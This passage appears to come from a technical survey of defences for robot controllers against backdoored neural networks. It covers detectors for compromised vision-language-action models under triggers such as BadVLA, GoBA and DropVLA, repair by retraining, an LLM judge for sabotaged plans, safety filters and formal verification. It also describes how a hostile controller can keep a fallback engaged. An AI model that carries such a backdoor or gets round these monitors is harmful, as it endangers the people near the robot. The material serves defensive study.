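| ReDiffuser | 15.14% / 0.29% | 69% / 4.4% | 100% / 16.67% |
| FIPER | 5.14% / 1.14% | 69.6% / 3.8% | 100% / 26.67% |
| TrustVLA | 18% / 50.86% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 0% / 8.33% |

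RND, which uses only the robot's state, matched TMT on the real arm, likely because the four tasks were similar and normal movements on a new task resembled those on the old ones. The test was small, with only 30 runs per test task, so even with no false alarms in 60 normal runs, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5%. RND also did well in simulation once it had recordings of every task, catching 99.2% of triggered runs under BadVLA, but only 60% under DropVLA. A detector that doesn't read the network's activations may therefore be good enough for a robot with a fixed set of tasks. Reading the activations is most useful when the robot has to do tasks for which there are no recordings.

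Unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason for TrustVLA's poor results, because even with recordings of every task it caught only 18.6% of triggered runs under GoBA and 10% under DropVLA. Its five statistics describe what BadVLA and INFUSE do to the activations, and GoBA and DropVLA seem to affect the activations differently. Fu and colleagues claim to detect only visual triggers, and part of DropVLA's trigger is in the written instruction. But GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which their claim covers.

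TMT's lead over the other detectors depends on the model under attack. In preliminary tests of GoBA on the π0.5 model, TMT caught 87.67% of triggered runs with no false alarms, and FIPER caught 86.67% with a false alarm rate of 8%. On a third model, VLA-Adapter, TMT caught 83.33% and ReDiffuser 79.67%, both with false alarm rates below 2%.

### How far to trust the comparison

TMT's developers ran the comparison themselves and describe it as post hoc, meaning they chose the analysis after the experiments. They also had to adapt the rival detectors, whose own developers might have tuned them better, to these models. Their version of FIPER uses only its score for unfamiliar observations and omits its measure of uncertainty about which action to take. No independent group seems to have published a test of TMT yet, and this comparison appears to be the only outside test of TrustVLA.

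The figures for unfamiliar tasks also assume that TMT has already detected a first incident, which it uses to select the layers to monitor. On unfamiliar tasks under GoBA, the token score alone caught 0.57% of triggered runs, and the transition score alone caught 83.43%. On familiar tasks, the token score alone caught 95.4%. TMT will therefore probably detect a trigger that first fires during a familiar task, and can then select layers for detecting later incidents, but it will probably miss a trigger that first fires during an unfamiliar task.

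An owner with several models needs a separate detector for each, because the activations of one network don't correspond to those of another. After updating a model, the owner has to record normal runs and fit its detector again. The monitoring is fast, and TMT's token score takes about 3.4 milliseconds per query. STRIP and TeCo have to run the whole model many times for each image, which was too slow for the real arm.

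None of these detectors can prove that a network has no backdoor. Proofs about what a network can output are possible, but they need an exact statement of the permitted outputs, and nobody has one for every camera image.

### Repairing the network after an alarm

Once an owner has found a trigger, she may be able to train the network to ignore it. *TMT* does this by self-distillation, in which the compromised network serves as its own teacher. The developers freeze one copy of the network, $\pi$, and train another copy, $\pi'$. They run the robot in two matching simulations, one with the trigger and one without. In both, the robot carries out the actions that the frozen copy chooses for the clean image $o$. The new copy then learns to give those actions for the clean image and for the matching image $\tilde{o}$ that contains the trigger, by making the following error as small as possible:

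$$\lVert \pi'(o) - \pi(o) \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi'(\tilde{o}) - \pi(o) \rVert^2.$$

The first term preserves the network's normal skill, and the second trains it to behave normally when the trigger is present. In a preliminary test on the three attacks, the success rate with the trigger present rose from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%. Without the trigger, it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

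This works without a healthy network to learn from, but the owner must be able to reproduce the trigger. An alarm shows only that something in the run was abnormal, so the owner still has to find out what set it off. If the network contains another trigger she hasn't found, the training doesn't target it.

Attempts to repair a compromised network without knowing the trigger have worked poorly so far. Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of the network's modules that differed most from a clean original, but the trigger still cut the robot's success rate by an average of 99.9% in networks compromised by BadVLA and 60.1% in those compromised by INFUSE. When they removed suspicious neurons from a network compromised by INFUSE, it failed all 500 runs of one test even without the trigger.

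### Checking a plan written in words

Some robots use a large language model as a planner. It turns a request such as "wash the dishes" into a list of steps, and other software carries them out. If the planner is compromised, the wrong goal appears in the text of the plan, where a monitor can find it without reading any activations. In a demonstration reported by Popular Science in 2026, researchers at Binghamton University asked a robot with a compromised planner to cut an apple, and it brought a plastic knife down on a model of a human hand.

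At the robotics conference IROS 2026, the group presented *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence that uses a second, trusted language model as a judge. PROTEA first reduces the description of the room to the objects involved in the plan. The judge then receives one step at a time, together with the current state of the room and the steps so far. If it classifies the step as harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, the language model updates the description of the room and PROTEA moves on to the next step. This record matters when harm builds up over several steps. For example, throwing away a box is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier.

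To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour into 750 household plans, drawing on a list of 91 examples such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful steps among five or more harmless ones. They used six language models as judges and compared PROTEA with a simple check in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

With the simple check, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-3-mini caught 86–96% of the harmful plans, while Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught 51–79%. PROTEA helped the three weaker judges considerably, especially on the harder plans. The better judges' detection rates hardly changed, but their precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful, fell from 90–96% to 69–81%. Judging one step at a time, they flagged harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. In a real household, where harmful plans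 are rare, most alarms would probably be false.

Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate". The six judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. But PROTEA checks only the plan, not how the robot carries it out. If the compromised network is the one that moves the arm, the arm may pick up the knife even when the plan is correct and the step is to put the carrot in the pot.

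## Blocking unsafe commands and falling back to a trusted controller

Unlike an alarm, a safety filter can stop a robot from carrying out a bad command. It sits between the controller and the motors and checks each command before it reaches them. If a command could lead to an unsafe state, the filter changes or replaces it. Most filters need no access to the inside of the network, and they work whether or not anyone has altered it.

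A common design is called Simplex. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, trace it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software while a system is running. It has three parts:

- An untrusted controller, here the neural network, proposes a command.
- A trusted fallback controller stands ready to take over. It is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it may do nothing but brake.
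- A decision module passes the network's command on if it is safe and otherwise uses the fallback. Once the robot is safe again, it hands control back to the network.

Only the fallback and the decision module have to be correct, so the owner can update the network without checking those two parts again.

The decision module passes a command only if the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards. A command that causes no collision itself can still leave the robot moving too fast to stop in time.

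### Braking in time

Suppose a box stands $d = 10$ cm ahead of the docking robot. The robot receives a command every $T = 0.2$ seconds and can brake at $a = 50$ cm/s². If the filter passes a speed $v$, the robot travels $vT$ before the next check and then needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. The filter therefore passes the command only if

$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

With these numbers, the highest permitted speed is about 23 cm per second. At 30 cm per second, the robot would cover 6 cm before the next check and still be 4 cm from the box. It would then need 9 cm to stop, so the filter blocks the command and brakes.

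Under fault B, the network commands 20 cm per second when the robot is 10 cm from the box, ten times the normal speed. The command passes because the robot would need only 8 cm: 4 cm of travel before the next check and 4 cm to stop. If the network then commands 30 cm per second, the filter blocks it, and the robot brakes and stops 2 cm from the box. The same reasoning applies at every step, because any command that passes leaves enough room to stop.

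Fault B never triggers this filter, even if the box stands right at the dock. Under this fault, the robot's speed is always 2 per second times the remaining distance, which satisfies the condition anywhere within 15 cm of the dock. Even the corners of the trigger zone are only about 14 cm from the dock. Faults A and C also pass, as they do with the obstacle monitor by Franchetti and colleagues. The filter guarantees that the robot won't hit the box, but the owner still needs a monitor to find out that the robot is misbehaving.

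### Changing the command as little as possible

Braking hard whenever a command fails the check can be needlessly disruptive. Many newer filters instead use a control barrier function, a method that *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast and minimally invasive. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter then requires

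$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to it, $h$ may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

Among the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command $u_{\text{net}}$:

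$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{net}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

For the docking robot, let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the box and let $\alpha(h)$ be 1 per second times $h$. Since $\dot h = -v$, the condition becomes $v \le d$, with $d$ in cm and $v$ in cm per second, so the robot can approach at up to 10 cm per second when it is 10 cm away. At that distance, the filter reduces fault B's command from 20 cm per second to 10 and leaves a healthy controller's command of 2 cm per second unchanged. If a robot arm at the same distance is commanded to move at 20 cm per second towards the box and 5 cm per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the box to 10 cm per second and keeps the sideways speed, so the arm can still slide past the box.

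The value of $\alpha$ matters because a real filter acts only at intervals. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the filter issues a command every 0.2 seconds, the robot covers at most 20% of the remaining distance in each step and never reaches the box. If $\alpha$ is 10 per second, a robot 10 cm from the box would be allowed to move at 100 cm per second and would cover 20 cm before the next check. This version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To allow for braking, the engineer can use $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is the robot's maximum deceleration. The inequality then requires full braking when $h$ reaches zero.

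### Shields for discrete actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of setting a speed. A filter for such a controller is usually called a shield. To build a shield, an engineer describes the robot with a finite set of states, and a program works out in advance which actions are safe in each state.

Suppose a robot drives along a line of cells towards a wall, at zero to three cells per step. The controller chooses "faster", "same" or "slower", which changes the speed by at most one before the robot moves. The program first marks the states in which every action makes the robot hit the wall on its next move. One such state is one cell from the wall at speed two, because the robot hits the wall even if it slows to one. The program then marks the states in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state. For example, if the robot is three cells from the wall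 at speed three, slowing down leaves it one cell away at speed two. The program repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark.

While the robot drives, the shield blocks every action that leads to a marked state. When the robot is six cells from the wall at speed two, the shield blocks "faster", although the robot would still be three cells from the wall afterwards. A shield with a correct map would also have stopped Vyas and colleagues' compromised network from stepping into the lava, whatever the trigger was.

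The number of states grows very quickly with the number of measurements, so nobody can build such a table for camera images. Model-predictive shielding needs no table. Before each action, it uses simulation to check whether the fallback controller could still recover afterwards, which is the same rule Simplex uses.

### Why the controller's intentions don't matter

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that safety filters can, in theory, correct any policy. The simplest proof by Bohrer and colleagues shows why. In their model, a robot moves along a straight line, and its controller may pick any speed up to a maximum $V$ if the distance to the obstacle is at least $TV$. Otherwise the robot must stop. The proof shows that the distance never becomes negative, no matter how many commands follow.

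The proof does not depend on how the controller picks the speed, so it applies equally to a healthy network, one with a backdoor and one trained to cause a crash. By contrast, a learned anomaly detector works only if the sabotage looks different from normal behaviour.

The guarantee does depend on four other things:

- True sensor readings. If the box is 7 cm away and the sensor reports 10 cm, the filter passes 20 cm per second, although the robot then needs 8 cm to stop.
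- A correct model, with a known limit on disturbances. On a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 25 cm/s², it needs 12 cm from 20 cm per second, and it hits the box.
- A working fallback. Braking is useless if the brakes have failed, and switching off the motors is a terrible fallback for a drone.
- A filter that the controller cannot alter or bypass, which is largely a matter of separate hardware.

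Engineers can allow for limited errors by planning for the worst case. If the distance reading might be wrong by 1 cm and the robot might brake at only 40 cm/s², the highest permitted speed at 10 cm falls from 23 to 20 cm/s. No margin is large enough if the error has no known limit, as when the attacker also controls the sensor.

A wrong assumption about how the robot moves can cause a collision. The straight-line model assumes that the robot stops instantly, so it would permit 50 cm per second at 10 cm from the box. A robot that has to brake would hit the box at full speed.

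### Filters with machine-checked proofs

Bohrer and colleagues went on to robots that steer, accelerate and need time to brake. Their robot follows a list of waypoints, each with a position, a curvature for the path and a permitted range of speeds. The filter checks whether the robot can still get its speed into that range before it arrives. On a straight path, the condition for the upper speed limit $v_h$ is

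$$vT + \frac{u}{2}T^2 + \frac{(v+uT)^2 - v_h^2}{2a} + \varepsilon \le d,$$

or else the robot must already be below the limit and stay there. Here $u$ is the acceleration that the controller proposes, $a$ is the maximum braking, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for imperfect driving. If $u$, $v_h$ and $\varepsilon$ are all zero, this is the braking rule from above. A low but nonzero $v_h$ suits docking, because it lets the robot touch the dock gently.

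The team proved two theorems with KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof. The first is that the robot's speed is within the permitted range whenever it is close to a waypoint. The second is that the robot can still reach its waypoint, which rules out a filter that keeps the robot safe by never letting it move. The first proof took 279 manual interventions and 53,883 automatic steps, and the second took 589 and 225,607.

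A tool called ModelPlex then derives the filter's conditions from the proven model. A second tool, VeriPhy, translates the conditions and the fallback into machine code and proves that the translation preserves the guarantee. This rules out programming errors in the filter, the part that must be correct for the system to be safe.

The finished filter checks the command and compares the robot's measured motion with the model, much like a plant residual. If the second check fails, the robot brakes, but the strong guarantee no longer applies because the physics may not match the proof's assumptions.

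Bohrer and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car on three courses, with several automatic controllers and with amateur human drivers, and found no safety violations. Between 0.1% and 4.7% of the checks on commands failed, so the filter interfered very little with these controllers. The checks on the motion failed much more often, from about 4% for a careful controller on tight turns to 66% on the fast course, where the cars averaged about 29 metres per second. For most of the time on that course, the evidence for safety therefore came from the simulation rather than the proof.

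Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, applied the approach to a neural network at HRL Laboratories, a research company, that was meant to steer an off-road vehicle for the US Army. Each waypoint also specified a heading, which made the geometry much harder. The team proved that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that a safe action is available in every safe state until the vehicle arrives. The proof took several person-months and was at least four times as large as the one by Bohrer and colleagues. The resulting check is a short list of inequalities, so it takes negligible time to compute.

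The filter worked in a simple simulation, where an early network reached more than 99% of the feasible waypoints. The real vehicle responded less accurately than the simulated one, so Kopylov and colleagues trained a new network in a more realistic simulator. The army's testers found that the new network stayed closer to the path and drove faster than the old controller, although it sometimes accelerated too aggressively. But the proof still applied to the simple vehicle model, so the team could not use the filter on the real vehicle. They thought their manual methods probably could not produce a proof for a more realistic model.

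The first definition of a safe state was also too cautious. It excluded so many waypoints from the vehicle's planner that it had to be relaxed and the proof redone. Even the relaxed version seemed to forbid some safe manoeuvres that the network had learned in training, so a provably correct filter can still block a good deal of harmless driving.

### Repeating the analysis while the robot drives

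Another approach is to predict where the network will take the robot and switch to the fallback if the prediction includes a collision. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. They used 100 recorded runs without obstacles to train a network to make a left turn, then put obstacles of random size in the robot's way.

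Every 0.2 seconds, a program called POLAR-Express computed a reachable set, which contains all the states the robot could enter over the next few steps under the network's control. If the set overlapped an obstacle, a fallback controller steered the robot around the obstacle at a constant distance. Meanwhile, the program kept analysing the network and returned control to it when the set no longer touched the obstacle.

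The fallback controlled the robot for longer when the program predicted further ahead. It was in control for 20.97 seconds (26.97% of the run) with 10 steps and 28.99 seconds (32.46%) with 30 steps, and the 30-step run took about 15% longer overall. This is partly because the program adds a margin of error at each step, so the predicted region grows until it touches obstacles that the robot would have missed. Longer predictions also took more computing time, so the program checked less often. Even with 10 steps, the more precise settings took longer than the 0.2 seconds available.

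Unlike the braking rule, which checks only the proposed command, this filter needs the network's weights for the POLAR-Express analysis. The analysis can predict a fault before the network gives the bad command, provided that the trigger depends on the robot's position and heading, which the analysis includes. Safety also depends on the fallback controller, which Yang and colleagues assumed to be safe without proving it.

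### Filters for vision-language-action models

A filter for a robot arm must first locate the obstacles. *VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, which uses a vision-language model to pick out the most critical obstacle in the camera image. It then corrects risky commands with a control barrier function and leaves the others unchanged. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead filters the model's whole sequence of planned actions at once. In a real-robot demonstration, the arm went around a bottle and finished its task.

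The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* uses the attention of the robot's own model, meaning the weight the model gives to each part of the image, to locate obstacles. This is convenient when the model is healthy, but a compromised model might give the obstacle no weight, and the filter would then protect the wrong thing. A separate, trusted detector avoids this problem.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, uses separate models to name and locate the hazard and then tracks it as it moves. The filter protects the gripper, wrist and forearm, which it represents as five ellipsoids. In simulation, it reduced the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the hazard from 65.62% to 27.27%, and raised the share in which the robot finished the task without disturbing it from 29.35% to 50.43%. The filter corrected about a quarter of the commands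 and took no more than 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

A collision rate of 27% is far from a guarantee of safety, and poor vision explains only part of it. In one test, replacing the camera's estimates with the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only from 22.44% to 18.43%. The filter also approximates how the arm's links move, ignores the hazard's motion between updates and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction as an experimental result, not a proven property.

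If no command satisfies all the constraints, this filter executes the network's original command. That may be tolerable when the network is only prone to mistakes, but it would be dangerous if the network were compromised. An owner who suspects sabotage should have the arm switch to a tested fallback instead.

### What the filter costs in performance

A filter can help a robot complete more tasks if collisions were the main reason it failed. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for four simulated tasks at two levels of difficulty. On average across these eight settings, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 23% to 75% and the share of completed tasks from 54% to 80%. The paper's own method, which applies the constraints while the model generates its actions, reached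 84% and 86% but needed about 50% more steps than AEGIS.

The results were much worse when the arm had to find another route. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle directly in the path of a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. They ran each combination 20 times. Without a filter, the arm collided in every run. With a filter based on a control barrier function, it never collided, but it often failed to finish. The table gives the share of completed tasks:

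| Model and task | No filter (every run collides) | Filter added | Filter and varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the training data didn't cover, and the network could no longer continue the task. Huang and colleagues largely solved this by recording 150 extra demonstrations that reached the goal by different routes, instead of 150 more of the direct route. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for varied routes without a blocking obstacle, and the higher figure is for routes around an obstacle.

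The varied training could not replace the filter. Without the filter, the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 65–80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35–50% with unfamiliar ones. Varied training is also unavailable to an owner who can't retrain her network. She has to accept the loss or buy a network that the supplier has trained to cope with a filter.

Some constraints are hard to enforce without blocking the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes a learned filter that stopped a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the problem to filters that learn only a yes-or-no distinction between safe and unsafe. Such a filter can't judge which of two commands is safer until the last moment.

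### Keeping the fallback engaged

A hostile controller can use the filter to stop the robot from completing its task. If the network commands 30 cm per second towards the box at every step, the filter blocks every command, so the robot stands still, as it does under fault A.

The attacker gains little from this if the fallback only brakes, because the network could have commanded a stop itself, which the filter always permits. The second theorem by Bohrer and colleagues doesn't prevent the network from stopping the robot. It shows that an acceptable way to the waypoint exists, but the network doesn't have to take it. The theorem also assumes that the robot is still moving forward, so it doesn't cover a robot that the network has already stopped.

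The objection is more serious where stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway or in a doorway that people need in a fire. If the fallback only brakes, an attacker could cause harm by triggering it at the right moment. A robot working in such places needs a fallback controller that can pull over or clear the doorway.

The most complete reply to a network that keeps triggering the filter is a fallback controller that can finish the task itself. Near the dock, the simple hand-written controller can do this, so repeated triggering only hands it the last few centimetres. The fallback in the Turtlebot study can steer around an obstacle but relies on the network to finish the turn, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may leave the robot somewhere the network can't recover from.

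If no such fallback exists, the owner can at least limit how long the network can interfere. The usual Simplex design returns control to the network as soon as the robot is safe, which is sensible after an accidental error. After repeated interventions, it is safer to lock the network out until a person has inspected the robot.

How well this works depends on how often the filter blocks commands from a healthy network. If it blocks 1% of them, a robot that receives five commands a second has one blocked every 20 seconds on average. A sabotaged network that keeps the fallback in control has all five blocked every second, so the difference is obvious almost immediately. But Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of the commands from an unaltered network, and the Turtlebot's fallback was in control for more than a quarter of the run. With such a filter, a lockout that reacted quickly to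 sabotage would also stop many healthy robots. The deadline of 40 seconds from the order to dock is then a better safeguard, because it applies whether the network or the filter stopped the robot.

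## Proving limits on what the network can output

Unlike a safety filter, formal verification can check the network before the robot moves. Engineers specify a set of inputs, such as every position within 30 cm of the dock, and a limit on the output, such as a speed of at most 8 cm per second. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network keeps to the limit for every input in the set. If the network exceeds the limit for some input in the set, a good verifier returns such an input, called a counterexample.

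This method works well against hidden behaviour because nobody has to guess the trigger. A proof covers all possible inputs, including the trigger that took 4.3 million random tests to find. A counterexample also shows the owner where the fault is, so she can retrain the network. The method requires the network's weights but not recordings or a working robot.

### Bounding a small network

Take a network with one input $x$, the robot's position in centimetres along one side of the floor, and four hidden units:

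$$h(x) = \text{relu}(x-340) - \text{relu}(x-341) - \text{relu}(x-359) + \text{relu}(x-360).$$

The function $\text{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $h$ be the extra speed, in cm per second, that the network adds to a healthy command. $h$ is 1 between 341 and 359, falls to 0 over one centimetre on either side, and is 0 everywhere else. The engineer wants to prove that $h$ never exceeds 0.5 between 0 and 400. This claim is false, and the verifier should detect this.

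The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each unit separately and combines the ranges. For $x$ in $[0, 400]$, the four units lie in $[0, 60]$, $[0, 59]$, $[0, 41]$ and $[0, 40]$. The lowest sum these ranges allow is $0 - 59 - 41 + 0 = -100$, and the highest is $60 - 0 - 0 + 40 = 100$. The true range is $[0, 1]$, so the result $[-100, 100]$ is correct but too wide to be useful.

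Splitting the range helps. On $[0, 340]$ all four units output 0, so $h = 0$, and one step covers 85% of the floor. But on $[345, 350]$ the first unit lies in $[5, 10]$, the second in $[4, 9]$, and the others are 0. Interval arithmetic bounds $h$ by $[5-9,\; 10-4] = [-4, 6]$, although $h$ is exactly 1 throughout. The value $-4$ would require $x$ to be 345 in the first unit and 350 in the second.

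Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping each unit as a formula in $x$. On $[345, 350]$ they give

$$(x - 340) - (x - 341) = 1,$$

so the verifier knows that $h$ breaks the limit on this whole piece and has exposed the band.

If a unit can be both on (positive) and off (zero) within a piece, no single line describes it, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. When $z$ runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, $\text{relu}(z)$ lies below the line that joins its two end points and above the line $\alpha z$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer, which is why the method is called bound propagation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten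 the bounds and runs on a graphics processor.

Over the whole floor, with $x$ in $[0, 400]$, even the best slopes narrow the result only from $[-100, 100]$ to about $[-85, 85]$, because each of the four units can be on or off. Linear bounds become accurate only when the pieces are small enough that most units stay on or stay off throughout each piece.

### Splitting until there is an answer

Branch and bound combines the two steps. The verifier computes bounds for a range of inputs and stops if they satisfy the limit. Otherwise it splits the range and repeats the process on each part. It also runs the network on individual inputs to look for one that breaks the limit. For $h$, a verifier that halves the range proves $[0, 200]$ and then $[200, 300]$ safe. The third split is at 350, where the network outputs 1, so the search ends with a counterexample.

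A much narrower band would hardly slow halving down. If the band were a thousandth of a centimetre wide, random testing would need about 1.2 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting it. Halving reaches pieces of that size after 19 splits, because linear bounds rule out the half without the band each time. But the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives ten pieces for one input and 100,000 for five.

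The verifier can also split on the units instead of the input. Once it has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a single linear formula. Four units have 16 on-off combinations, of which only five can occur here, one for each straight section of $h$. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponentially long running times in the worst case.

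SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers use logic to search these combinations. In the example, the first unit can't be off while the second is on, because no $x$ is both below 340 and above 341. A solver that finds this contradiction records it and skips all four combinations that contain it. The verifier NeuralSAT learns from failed combinations in this way.

Mixed-integer solvers, which engineers also use for scheduling and logistics, need the network as a list of inequalities. For a unit with input $z$ and output $y$, these are

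$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \le M(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is either 0 or 1 and $M$ is a number larger than any value in the network. If $\delta = 0$, the inequalities force $y = z$, and if $\delta = 1$, they force $y = 0$. Asked for the largest possible $h$, the solver returns 1 and a position in the band.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop with the answer "unknown", as happens when it bounds $[0, 400]$ once without splitting it. Incomplete methods are faster, so an owner can reasonably try one first. Both kinds should be sound, meaning that any limit they prove holds.

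### Curves and products

Many controllers use smooth functions such as tanh instead of relu. A smooth curve has no straight sections to list, so the verifier encloses it between lines and splits the unit's input range until the lines are close enough. For tanh between 0 and 2, the lower line joins the ends of the curve. At 1, the line is at 0.48 and the curve is at 0.76, so the error is 0.28. After a split at 1, the errors in the middle of the two halves are 0.08 and 0.04. α,β-CROWN uses a method called GenBaB to split many kinds of curves. The splitting may never end if the network's output exactly touches the limit.

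Products of two outputs work similarly. Suppose a robot tips over if its sideways acceleration, the product of its forward speed $v$ and its turn rate $\omega$, is too high. If the network's outputs lie between 0 and 20 cm per second for $v$ and between 0 and 1 radian per second for $\omega$, then

$$\max(0,\; v + 20\omega - 20) \;\le\; v\omega \;\le\; \min(v,\; 20\omega).$$

At $v = 10$ and $\omega = 0.5$, the true product is 5 and the bounds are 0 and 10. Halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error from 5 to 1.25. Transformers, the type of network used in vision-language-action models, contain many such products because their attention layers multiply values that the network has computed.

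The properties must also be in a format the verifiers can read. The contest's older format had no trigonometric functions, so a power-grid benchmark included the calculation that needed them as extra layers in the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the benchmark's 69 questions in 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a new format that handles nonlinear operations and properties involving several networks. An owner who trusts her current controller and receives an update could use this format to try to prove that the old and new networks' outputs never differ by more than 1 cm per second.

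### How large a network verifiers can handle

Some of the earliest methods could handle at most 20 hidden units, according to Tran and Xiang. For years the standard test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks used to advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The first attempts to prove ten properties of these networks used an SMT solver called Reluplex. Each check took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

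Each question in the contest consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Related questions are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. In the main part of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT answered 90% and PyRAT 78%. Excluding one benchmark with very small networks, which supplied 1,080 of the questions, α,β-CROWN answered 92%.

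These are its results on seven of the 2025 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
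| Photo classifier, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Photo classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Large photo classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, but α,β-CROWN answered a smaller share of the questions about them. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The designers of the three benchmarks in between also removed questions that a simple method could answer, and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest.

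A defender against backdoors needs proofs that cover wide ranges of inputs. Of these seven benchmarks, only cersyve covers the entire state space, and its networks have at most about 4,000 weights. Younesi and colleagues' docking controller has five inputs and about 100,000 weights. A verifier could probably prove limits on its output for parts of its floor, but it is less clear that it could cover every position, heading and goal in a reasonable time.

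In 2026, thirteen verifiers competed on 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues had already observed that the best tools were converging on the same method, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. Much of the remaining progress comes from reducing the number of splits that branch and bound makes. For example, *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input range, which more than halved total running time in one application to control systems.

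### Can an owner trust the verifier?

A verifier is a program and may contain errors. SoundnessBench, one of the 2025 benchmarks, tests for this with 50 questions that all have a counterexample, many of them deliberately hard to find, so any "proof" a verifier returns is wrong. NeuralSAT returned 12 of these false proofs and CORA, another verifier, returned 18. For a defender this is the most worrying result of the contest, because a hidden trigger is also a counterexample that is hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers designed the benchmark.

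SobolBox, a program in the contest, relies on sampling. It evaluates the network at many well-spread inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the limit holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 100 questions whose answers were known in advance, SobolBox answered 10 correctly and received 33 penalties.

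Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in 2026, which suggests that it works well, but an owner may want stronger evidence for a tool used to decide whether a robot is safe. Running two unrelated verifiers is a simple precaution. It would be better if verifiers wrote out each proof in a form that a short, separate program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the contest. Even when a proof is correct, the robot can behave slightly differently, because computers round numbers in different ways.

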